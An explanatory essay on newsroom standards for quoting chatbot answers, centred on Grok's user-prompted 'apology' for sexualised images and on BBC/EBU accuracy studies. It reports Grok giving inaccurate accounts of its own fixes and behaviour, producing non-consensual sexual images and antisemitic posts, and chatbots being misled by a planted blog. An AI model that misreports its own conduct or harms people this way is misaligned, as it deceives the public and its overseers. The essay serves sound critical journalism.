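# Newsroom standards for broadcasting and publishing chatbot answers

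## How chatbot answers reach news audiences

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, that answers questions using a language model. News organisations now put these answers before their audiences, sometimes openly and sometimes without realising it. On the American cable channel Newsmax, the host Lidia Curanaj asked Mike Nellis, a former senior adviser to Kamala Harris, about "class-based internationalism", a phrase Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had used. Curanaj told viewers that the programme had asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for a definition, and read it out. According to the definition, workers in all countries share an interest in opposing capitalism and should put class solidarity above national loyalty. Nellis asked whether the panel was now taking political opinions from Grok, and the co-host Bob Brooks answered that it was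 "just the definition". When Nellis brought Grok up again, Curanaj exclaimed, "It's not Grok, it's the definition!" Mediaite reported the exchange in *Newsmax Guest Floored By Host Citing a Grok Definition in Her Question*.

The dispute was over whether a chatbot's definition deserved the authority of a dictionary entry, which is how two presenters had treated it. Nobody in the studio argued that the definition was wrong, and it may be a fair one. When and on what terms a news organisation may treat a chatbot's words this way depends on what the words are evidence of, whether anyone has checked them, what the audience hears about their origin, and who is responsible for them if they turn out to be false.

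### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Developers run an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code through the function and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. They then train it further to favour the kind of reply that human raters or other models score as helpful. To answer a question, the program runs the function on the question, picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the function again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

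Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, favouring the more likely candidates. Suppose that at ten points in a reply the model gives its first choice a probability of 90 per cent. The program will take the first choice at all ten points only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so roughly two replies in three will depart from it somewhere. Many of these departures are harmless, such as swapping one synonym for another. But a departure can also change a name or a date, or add or drop the word "not". Because the program chooses later words to fit the text already there, a small early error can lead to a convincing but false explanation.

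The company that operates a chatbot places its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question, or prompt, and the model works from both. Most users never see the system prompt, though xAI publishes Grok's. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reported that in July 2025 the company added lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints sourced from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then made antisemitic posts. This sequence does not prove that those lines alone caused the posts, but a presenter who read out an answer from Grok that week would have broadcast text shaped by instructions that the newsroom had not written and that the audience knew nothing about.

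Some products also search the web or a private archive before they reply. *EBU Neo* (Noir, 2025) describes Neo, a chatbot of this type that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, built for its members. Neo retrieves relevant news stories and then generates its answer from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Searching helps with recent events, because a model's training data stops at some date. RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave outdated answers when public broadcasters asked them "Who is the Pope?" in late May and early June 2025, a few weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded Francis.

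A chatbot that searches the web can still give false answers, because it relies on the pages it finds. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes a case in which a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true.

None of these steps tests whether the finished sentence is true. The model has learned to produce prose that resembles accurate, well-informed writing, and it can do so whether or not it has the facts, so fluency is weak evidence of accuracy. People often reveal their ignorance by hesitating or being vague, but a chatbot's invented answer, which specialists call a hallucination, can read as smoothly as a correct one. Pickr's *ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), a note on an Australian radio segment, compares a hallucination to a lie "without the intent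 of deception". According to The Decoder's *Media personalities stumble as ChatGPT invents presidential pardon history*, well-known commentators repeated episodes that ChatGPT had made up about the history of American presidential pardons. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters tested four chatbots and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers.

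The wording of the question also matters, because the model generates its reply as a continuation of that wording. "Why is class-based internationalism Marxist?" assumes a conclusion that "What is class-based internationalism?" leaves open, and a reply to it will tend to assume the same. The toolkit that BBC/EBU researchers published alongside the broadcasters' study lists "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording" among the faults of AI assistants, and includes under it sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the person asking. Newsmax's viewers heard that the programme had asked Grok "for a definition" but did not hear the prompt itself.

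Chatbots' replies also change over time. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok generated a post correctly stating that officials had confirmed his death. Futurism found that by the next morning it was generating posts that described Kirk as alive and the reports as satire. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested several chatbots on false claims from the internet over a number of months. Some corrected an error within days, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept repeating theirs. A reply quoted by a newsroom therefore shows only what the chatbot produced for one prompt at one time.

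### Five routes to the audience

The most direct route is for a presenter or writer to pass on a chatbot's answer as fact. This happened in the Newsmax case, although Curanaj named Grok before reading its answer.

Chatbot text can also reach audiences as a quotation attributed to a person, which leaves them no way to know that a chatbot was involved. On 14 April 2026 *The New York Times* attributed remarks to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, that he had not made. In a later note, quoted by CJR (the *Columbia Journalism Review*), the paper explained that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and "rendered" the summary "as a quotation". According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the correction came on 1 May, 17 days after publication.

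Broadcasters also interview chatbots on air. On 14 September 2026, NBC's *3rd Hour of Today* showed its entertainment correspondent, Chloe Melas, in a video call with Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *NBC News interviews AI actress Tilly Norwood on Today* that the programme treated Norwood much like any celebrity guest, and that Melas later described glitches and memory lapses.

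News outlets can also report a chatbot's remark as news in its own right, either as a statement or as an event. Around New Year 2026, several outlets reported that Grok had apologised for generating sexualised images of minors. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collected the headlines, including Reuters' "Grok says" and Newsweek's "Grok Apologizes". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked for the apology.

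Finally, a news organisation can offer an answer bot, a chatbot under its own name that answers its audience's questions. The app of Sweden's public radio has one that uses only the broadcaster's own journalism, according to the EBU's *Ask away* (2025). *The Washington Post* has placed one labelled "Dive Deeper" in the middle of an article, according to Straight Arrow News' *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game*.

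An editor can catch a mistake before a chatbot's answer goes into a script or a quotation goes into print, although at the *Times* nobody did. In a live interview, and in every exchange with an answer bot, the words reach the audience first. Martin Schori, a former director of AI at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, says in CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that the paper's chatbot has answered seven or eight million questions and that the paper has not had "a single email about that". Schori concludes that people use the chatbot because it works. He may be right, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy, since readers who ask a bot for an answer often can't tell when it is wrong.

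### How many people use chatbots, and for what

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences around the world. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, up from 7 per cent a year before. Only 1 per cent called it their main source of news. Use was 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. Trust was higher among chatbot users, 44 per cent of whom trust news from chatbots, compared with 20 per cent of all respondents. An editor who puts chatbot output on air is therefore addressing a majority inclined to doubt it and a growing minority inclined to accept it.

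Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. In Britain, 75 per cent of online adults read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes, according to figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited in the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

Figures for newsrooms are older and less complete. *Gen AI and Journalism* (Attard, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites one survey in which 49.4 per cent of journalists used AI every day and another in which 63 per cent of Australian journalists had not used generative AI at work in the past year. The figures differ partly because the surveys covered different places. The first seems to come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of 221 journalists in the Global South, which CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026) also draws on. Both figures cover transcription, research and other work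 that audiences never see. In Australia, Attard and colleagues found that most experiments were still confined to such work.

Complaints also give little idea of how often chatbot output is broadcast. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) shows that the regulator held five broadcasting complaints mentioning ChatGPT over nearly three years, but not what ChatGPT had to do with any of them. Viewers can hardly complain about a chatbot's words if they think the words are the presenter's.

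### Source, attribution and verification

Under newsroom rules for handling other people's claims, which predate chatbots, a source is a person, document or recording that a report relies on and that someone can check or hold to account. A witness can explain how they know what they say and stands to lose something by lying. A rival reporter can read a court record. A reporter could not check Grok's definition or hold anyone to account for it in these ways. If Curanaj had asked Grok where the definition came from, the program would have generated more text by the same process, and that text might not have been accurate. A chatbot that links to web pages can lead a reporter to sources, but the pages are the sources, and the reporter has to read them.

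Attribution means saying in the report who or what a statement comes from. It lets the audience judge how much weight to give the statement, and it lets anyone who wants to challenge the statement trace its source. In one Newsmax interview, the attribution did not last to the end, by which point "we asked Grok" had become "It's not Grok."

A journalist who puts words in quotation marks claims that someone used exactly those words, while one who paraphrases claims only to give their sense. Peter Vandermeersch, of the publisher Mediahuis, admitted after a scandal over AI-made quotations that he had "wrongly put words into people's mouths" that he should have presented as paraphrase. One of the people misquoted, who wrote the CJR article on the affair, objected that even a paraphrase needs an original remark, and there had been none. Broadcasting regulators also require accuracy about what people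 said when no AI is involved. New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority ordered TVNZ to air a statement about a news report that risked seriously misleading viewers about what President Trump had said, even though TVNZ maintained that the report reflected its genuine interpretation.

Verifying a statement means confirming it with evidence independent of whoever made it, so the evidence for a chatbot's answer has to come from outside the chatbot. Asking it again doesn't verify the answer, because the second reply comes from the same model and may simply be different, as with Grok's posts about Kirk. Asking another chatbot is not much better. When the BBC journalist planted the false blog post, three AI products gave the same answer because all three were repeating that one invented page. A producer at Newsmax could have checked the definition against Ocasio-Cortez's own remarks or a reference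 work on socialist thought, and cited that source instead of Grok.

### Why live broadcasting is harder

Live programmes do not have time for all of this. The problem is older than chatbots. On 22 July 2025 James O'Brien, a presenter on the British talk station LBC, read out a listener's text message which claimed that a Jewish school had taught contempt for Arabs. RadioToday's *Ofcom resolves LBC issue over listener text message* (2026) reports that Ofcom received 265 complaints and found that the message, and its framing on air, had the potential to be highly offensive. A presenter using a chatbot in the studio is in a similar position, with a few seconds to decide whether to read out a text of unknown reliability. Unlike a chatbot answer, the listener's message had a sender whom the station could try to contact.

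Labels are also harder to convey on air than online. A website can keep a label beside an AI-generated paragraph for as long as the page is up. On radio, someone has to read the label aloud, and listeners who tune in afterward miss it. Television can keep a caption on the screen, and by Nellis's account Newsmax showed a screenshot of Grok's answer, but a viewer listening from the next room would have heard only the presenter.

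Clips then circulate without whatever explanation the broadcast gave. On *3rd Hour of Today*, co-host Al Roker introduced the Norwood interview before it ran. A week later, Euronews' *AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood suffers embarrassing glitch during now-viral interview* (2026) covered the moment the interview went wrong. Anyone who came across that moment on social media saw it with whatever introduction the poster had written.

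## What a chatbot's statement is evidence of

News stories usually quote a chatbot's reply without its prompt, so readers can't judge what the reply is worth. It may be evidence about the matter it describes, as a driver's account is evidence about a crash. It may also be evidence about the program that generated it, and a reply that gives no information about its subject can still reveal a fair amount about the program.

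A reporter who relies on a chatbot's reply to establish facts about the world is treating it as testimony, and the program as a source. A reporter can also cite a reply as an event that shows how the program behaves. This doesn't require trusting the program, but the reporter needs an accurate record of what happened, the conditions in which it happened (above all the prompt) and some idea of how often it happens. In the first days of January 2026, many news organisations mistook an event of this kind for testimony.

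### How Grok came to "apologise"

In late December 2025 Grok gained an "edit image" button on X, Musk's social network. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly. Some of the photographs showed children.

On Wednesday 31 December a user told Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note" explaining the episode to people who had missed it (Orland, 2026, *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*). Grok generated a letter to the "Dear Community" expressing deep regret for an image of two girls aged roughly 12 to 16, attributing it to a failure in safeguards and stating that xAI was reviewing the matter. On Thursday night another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok's reply included the line "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Techdirt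 found that other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks.

Several of the best-known headlines were based on other replies. On Thursday, when a user asked whether Grok had made such pictures of minors, it generated a reply about "isolated cases" and continuing improvements. On Friday, in reply to a user who complained of having warned xAI for days, it generated the sentence "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The Daily Beast found that Grok generated a denial for another user the same day: "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis or intimate scenarios." A reporter who saw that reply first could have used the same method to write that Grok denied making such images.

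Reuters' first headline, which survives in CP24's *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026), treated the chatbot as a spokesman. CNBC reported that Grok "said it was 'urgently fixing' the issue". The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentioned lower down that a user had asked for the apology. The German broadcaster DW reported that Grok was "searching for solutions". CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* went further and reported that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility", which was nearly the opposite of what had happened.

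Some outlets went further and attributed Grok's words to xAI. Mashable did so in its headline, *xAI admits that Grok generated images of minors in minimal clothing*. International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Faces Criticism* that the people behind the chatbot had issued an apology. Belanger (2026), in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"*, checked the feeds of Grok, xAI, X Safety and Musk and found no official acknowledgement. Reporters who wrote to xAI received the reply "Legacy Media Lies", which The Daily Beast identified as automatic.

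The mistake also spread to people reporters interviewed. CBS News quoted Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, who criticised xAI for "saying" that the cases were isolated. That description came from Grok's reply to a user, and nobody at xAI is known to have made the same claim.

The company's actual response was quite different. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) (the initials stand for child sexual abuse material) reports that X Safety, the platform's safety account, posted an official response on Saturday 3 January that blamed users for their prompts and offered no apology for Grok. Techdirt notes that on the following Tuesday the magazine Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok published in under five minutes. According to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks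 Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company did not announce until 14 January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It had placed narrower limits on image generation the week before. When readers were told on 2 January that a fix was urgently under way, no one had confirmed it.

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) replaced the "Grok says" in Reuters' earlier report with a count of what Grok was producing and the experience of Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, after users told Grok to undress her in a New Year's Eve photograph. Bloomberg also revised its coverage during 2 January. By the afternoon it was running Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), and two hours later Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke,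 France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Neither headline relies on a statement from Grok. Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026) has an editor's note about additional reporting, but it still includes the claim that Grok "acknowledged" the problem. Techdirt found about a week later that most of the misleading articles were still online under their original headlines.

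### An apology from the same account that did come from the company

Six months earlier, Grok's account had published a different kind of apology. In July 2025, after an update, Grok generated posts praising Hitler and suggesting that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. That Saturday, the account published a series of posts that began, "First off, we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced."

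TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* judged that the apology posts appeared to be an official statement by xAI, not text generated by Grok. AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) attributed the words to the company without qualification, as did Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The content of the posts supports this attribution, since they used "we" for the company and traced the fault to a code change "upstream of the @grok bot", separate from the language model, that had been active for 16 hours. A chatbot can invent such details, so they do not settle who wrote the posts. But xAI had also deleted some of the offending posts, taken the chatbot offline for a while and altered its published system prompts, which further supports the attribution.

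In a transcript from Boise State Public Radio (2025), the NPR presenter tells listeners that X "has issued an apology via Grok". This short phrase identifies X as the speaker and the chatbot's account as the channel.

A genuine company statement still comes from an interested party. xAI said that faulty code had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The historian Angus Johnston called this explanation "easily falsified" and pointed to a widely shared antisemitic exchange that Grok had started, with no bigoted post before it in the thread. Johnston could contradict xAI because the company had committed itself to an account of what went wrong, whereas the letter that Grok generated in December was not a company account that critics could dispute.

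### What an apology requires

Someone who apologises does more than describe what happened. In *Chatbot apologies*, the philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz count expressing remorse, taking responsibility and repairing trust among the essential functions of an apology. An admission works in a similar way. Once a company admits that its safeguards failed, a regulator can hold it to that admission, and a victim can ask what it has done since.

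Someone who makes an admission must know the facts, or the admission is a guess. They must also be answerable, so that they face consequences for a false admission or an empty promise. A night-shift engineer may know what broke but have no authority to speak for the firm, while the chief executive has that authority but may not know what broke. Reporters check both conditions by asking who is speaking and in what capacity.

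Grok's letter fails on both counts. A stranger asked for it and chose its tone. Grok composed it from the prompt, its training and perhaps the surrounding posts, which may have supplied the date and the girls' estimated ages. Nothing on record suggests that Grok could see xAI's internal discussions or its engineers' work. Nobody can hold a program to a promise, although people can hold the company that runs it accountable for other things.

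The best defence of the headlines is to dispute the point about access, since xAI could put a prepared statement into Grok's system prompt and the replies would then carry company information. But Musk had already undercut this defence when X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025. Users asked Grok why, and Gizmodo collected at least three contradictory answers, including a corporate-sounding one about inappropriate posts and a political one about Gaza. AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* adds that one of its own reporters got an explanation about loosened filters. The political version made the best story, and The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) gave it as the cause in the headline. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and, as quoted in RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide'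 row* (2025), said that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Musk had his own reasons to play the matter down, but he was well placed to judge what Grok can know about company decisions, and the contradictory answers support his claim.

Grok's letter therefore shows nothing about whether xAI regretted the images or was repairing the fault, though both may have been true. The letter can't even establish that the image it describes existed. The images were real, but the evidence for them was in the public feed and in screenshots of the requests and results. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation in which ChatGPT, when prompted, apologised for recommending the hiring of a giraffe, although it had never made that recommendation.

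### Putting numbers on it

Probability theory has a simple tool for asking how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

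Suppose an editor thinks, before reading Grok's letter, that there is a 30 per cent chance that xAI regrets the images and is fixing the fault. A user who types "write a heartfelt apology note" will get an apology perhaps 95 times in 100 whether or not this is true, because the company's attitude doesn't affect how Grok responds to the prompt. Since the letter is equally likely either way, the editor's estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

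The true ratio may not be exactly 1. A contrite company might adjust its chatbot to treat the subject more seriously, which could make an apology slightly more likely. If the chance of an apology is 95 in 100 when the company is contrite and 90 in 100 when it is not, the ratio is about 1.06, and the editor's estimate rises from 30 per cent to 31.

Grok's refusal to withdraw its apology is evidence about which prompts it will follow, not about xAI, though a reader might see it as a speaker standing by its word. Belanger reports that dril, a well-known joke account on X, told Grok to take the apology back and tell its critics that they were "the real pedophiles". Grok replied, "No can do—my apology stands." But dril had also asked for an accusation of a serious crime, and chatbots often refuse such requests. Grok did comply with the user who asked only for defiance.

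An apology from the company itself would be stronger evidence that it is sorry. Suppose a contrite company would publish one 60 times in 100, and an unrepentant company, hoping to calm regulators, 20 times in 100. An apology is then three times as likely from a contrite company, so it raises the editor's estimate that the company is contrite from 30 per cent to 56. These figures are invented for illustration, but the difference between a company's apology and a chatbot's doesn't depend on the exact values. A public apology exposes a company to lawsuits and follow-up questions, so companies that are not sorry have a reason to avoid it, whereas a user can get an apology from a chatbot without taking those risks.

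The same test weakens some of the critics' arguments. Orland took "Legacy Media Lies" as a clear sign of how casually xAI was treating the accusations, and The Present Age argued that it should have led the coverage. But xAI sent those words to one newsroom after another, and was still sending them to Reuters after it had announced its limits on Grok. An automatic reply sent regardless of the question is weak evidence of how xAI viewed any one question. Nobody at xAI added anything to it for days, which is better evidence, and so is Musk's conduct. Reuters found that on 2 January, as the images spread, Musk was posting laugh-cry emojis in response to pictures of famous people in bikinis, which is hard to reconcile with contrition at the top of the company.

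### Is the company not responsible for what Grok publishes?

xAI built Grok, runs it and lets it post to the public under the product's name, so it is natural to ask why readers shouldn't hold the company to what appears there. In one sense they should. Masnick and Bode, in *Grok stories*, follow lawsuits by people who argue that xAI should be liable for the non-consensual images Grok made of them.

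But a company can be responsible for something without having said it. A brewery is responsible when one of its bottles explodes, though the explosion is not a statement by the brewery. If Grok's letter misled the public about a review that was not happening, that is another complaint against xAI, and a reporter can ask the company whether it stands by the letter and whether there is a review. A headline that says the company apologized lets it avoid those questions. Belanger observed that xAI appeared to be relying on Grok to answer for itself, and each story that quoted Grok's replies as a response made this easier.

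xAI is also partly to blame for the confusion, since it has used the same account for its own announcements and for Grok's replies. A reporter can't tell them apart by the account name, and has to look at whether a user's prompt sits above the post and ask the company when in doubt.

### When the output itself is the news

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 deserved the coverage they got. A widely used product had publicly posted praise of Hitler, and xAI then removed some of the posts. Reporters had to establish whether the posts were authentic and what had led to them, but not whether Grok was right or had views.

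The rewritten Reuters story is a good model. Its reporters looked at public requests to Grok over ten minutes in the middle of a Friday and counted 102 attempts to have people edited into bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, over a quarter in total. The reporters described the sample, gave examples of the prompts and acknowledged that they could not establish the full scale. The New York Times (2026) later estimated conservatively that at least 1.8 million posts, 41 per cent of those it examined, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model and a broader definition and estimated just over three million. These figures don't support the phrase "isolated cases", which was just a plausible thing for a chatbot to generate.

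After the company announced its limits, testing Grok also served reporters better than asking it. Nine Reuters reporters prompted Grok to see whether it would still make non-consensual sexualised images. The public account was producing them less often, but the chatbot still made them, even after the reporters warned it that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated. If they had only asked, Grok might have told them it had stopped, whether or not it had.

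A single story can contain both uses of output. In August 2026 some Grok users began receiving paragraphs of gibberish. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, describes a user who asked for a PDF file and got word salad. TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault and concluded that it probably affected a small group. TechCrunch reported the event soundly and made the limits of its reporting clear. xAI did not answer its request for comment. Grok's account, replying to annoyed users, generated an explanation that the glitch was rare and temporary and that all services were running normally according to the official status page. The summary in The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to xAI a statement that services remained operational. If that rests on Grok's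 reply, it repeats the January mistake on a small scale. The status page is a company document, and a reporter could have cited it directly.

### Can a model report on its own workings?

Some researchers think language models have a limited ability to report on their own internal states. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He planted the internal pattern for a particular concept in Claude models while they ran, and asked whether they noticed anything. The best models detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Under laboratory conditions, a model's account of itself may therefore be some evidence of its internal states, but it is inconsistent.

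This does not justify the January reports. Reporters wanted to know whether a company was sorry and what its engineers were doing, and neither fact is inside the model. It also does little to support stories in which a chatbot explains why it behaved badly last week. Orland points out that models asked to account for their own reasoning tend to make up a process that sounds right.

### Opinions and predictions

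Lighter stories are harder to judge. In October 2026 International Business Times UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026) covered an exchange on X in which a user told Grok to remove "fake gods" from an image and it left Jesus in. Grok defended the choice by citing historical sources and Christian claims, and disclaimed any personal belief. Its answer is no better evidence about Jesus than those sources, which were already available. The exchange is also just one result of one prompt. It could be a real story if Grok treats the figures of one religion differently from those of another, but to find out, a reporter would have to make the same request with many images and count the results, as Reuters did with the bikini requests.

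A chatbot's opinion can pass that test. The Present Age recalls that in November 2025 Grok was rating Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. The ratings were not evidence of Musk's fitness, but they were worth reporting because they showed that a chatbot people might consult on other subjects was flattering its owner.

Stories headlined "ChatGPT predicts the winner", which are common before cup finals and elections, are harder still, because a forecast can turn out to be right. Newspapers gave similar coverage to Paul, the octopus that picked winners at the 2010 football World Cup, but few readers can have mistaken his picks for analysis. A chatbot's pick looks like analysis because it comes with a paragraph about form, injuries and past meetings, any of which may be out of date or invented.

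One correct pick is weak evidence that a chatbot can forecast. Suppose again a prior of 30 per cent, this time that the chatbot gets 70 per cent of two-way contests right rather than doing no better than a coin. One correct pick has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 divided by 0.5, or 1.4, and raises the probability from 30 to 37.5 per cent. Seven right out of ten gives a ratio of about 2.3 and raises it to roughly 50 per cent. Seventy right out of a hundred gives a ratio of more than 3,000, which would settle the matter. A newsroom can therefore eventually tell its audience whether a chatbot forecasts better than chance if it records every forecast before the event, publishes the prompt and keeps score, but not if it runs a single pick and mentions it again only when it turns out to be right.

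Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem either. If a reporter asks ChatGPT a hundred times who will win and it names the same team 62 times, the reporter has measured how ChatGPT's answers vary, not the team's chance of winning. Readers who confuse the two could lose money on bets. The Present Age notes that Grok is the main chatbot on the betting platforms Polymarket and Kalshi.

It would be wrong to treat every such item as a scandal, and an editor can run one safely as entertainment.

 

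### Rewriting the headline

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many English-language newsrooms follow, has warned since 2023 against language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems. Its guidance, summarised in Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, also reminds journalists that people with their own biases and aims build these systems. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objects in particular to wording that credits a chatbot with the ability to reflect on its past behaviour, as "apologises", "admits" and "acknowledges" do.

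Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". The second half reports an event, and a reporter who has seen the image or reliable screenshots can keep it. The first half has to go, and the company belongs in its place:

"Elon Musk's Grok Generated Sexual Image of Young Girls; xAI Has Not Said What It Will Do"

The letter can still appear in the story, with its prompt: "A user told Grok to write a heartfelt apology, and the program produced one. Another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, and it produced that too."

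## Reporting a chatbot's answer as fact

A news organisation reports a chatbot's answer as fact when it gives its audience a claim about the world that only the answer supports. This is true even if a presenter says "according to ChatGPT" before reading out a death toll. An editor can test a script by setting the chatbot's answer aside and checking what other evidence supports the claim. On Newsmax, the only other support for the chatbot's definition of "class-based internationalism" was the presenters' sense that it sounded right.

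### An invented presidential pardon

After President Joe Biden pardoned his son Hunter in December 2024, American commentators looked for earlier presidents who had pardoned relatives. Ana Navarro-Cárdenas, a commentator on CNN and the talk show *The View*, posted on X that Woodrow Wilson had pardoned his brother-in-law Hunter deButts. Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge found no evidence that Wilson had a brother-in-law by that name. On 3 December, Navarro-Cárdenas told users who had challenged the post to "Take it up with Chat GPT", according to The Decoder.

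Esquire and other outlets published similar errors at about the same time, including the claim that George H.W. Bush had pardoned his son Neil. Nobody has established where these errors came from. They may be ordinary human mistakes, although ChatGPT consistently gave Lopatto false answers about presidential pardons.

Because Navarro made the claim on X, people with time to search could reply where its readers would see them. A viewer who doubts a claim on a talk show has no similar place to reply, and the programme has moved on by the time they have looked it up. This may be one reason there are few documented cases of a broadcaster reading out a false chatbot answer and later correcting it.

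### How often chatbots get the news wrong

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. It lifted its usual block on these companies' access to its websites for the study. BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers and found significant issues in 51 per cent, according to Tobitt's *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (2025). Sixty-two answers quoted BBC articles, and eight quotations (13 per cent) either differed from the article or did not appear in it. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19 per cent of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors.

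Some of these errors could have done harm on air. Gemini's answer on vaping was that the National Health Service recommends other methods to smokers who want to quit, but the NHS does recommend vaping to them. A presenter who read that answer out on a health phone-in would have given smokers the reverse of the official advice.

The BBC then joined the EBU for the larger study that produced the 45 per cent figure, which involved 22 broadcasters from 18 countries working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 real audience questions to the free versions of the same four chatbots. Some added local questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added a slant missing from its source. An issue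 counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the user. When lesser issues were included, 81 per cent of the answers had a problem.

The 45 per cent combines faults that matter to a newsroom in different ways. The EBU reports significant sourcing problems in 31 per cent of answers, accuracy problems in 20 per cent and missing context in 14 per cent. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with problems in 72 per cent of its answers, against 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Each of the four had accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of its answers. The accuracy figure matters most to a presenter about to read an answer aloud, because about one answer in five contained a serious factual error. The sourcing figure matters more to a producer checking the answer, because it shows how often the links don't help.

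The error rate also depends heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9 per cent of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, and in 47 per cent of the answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The rate was slightly higher for answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Chatbots were weakest on stories where the facts were changing or in dispute, which are also the stories where a newsroom is most tempted to ask for a quick answer.

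The chatbots refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions, about 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the BBC's earlier study. One BBC reviewer complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when a good journalist would have told the audience that nobody knew. Copilot's outdated answer about the Pope, generated for the Dutch broadcaster NOS, even included the date of Francis's death.

### What has changed since

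The broadcasters tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced with much stronger models. The answers were already improving in 2025. In a rough comparison between the first study and the BBC's share of the second, the proportion of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance would typically produce a difference of about four points, so a fall of 14 is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31 to 25 per cent, is less certain. The BBC had also moved from paid to free versions of three of the chatbots, which would tend to make any improvement look smaller.

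When the EBU (2025) published the second study, it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. Other organisations have run newer tests, with mixed results.

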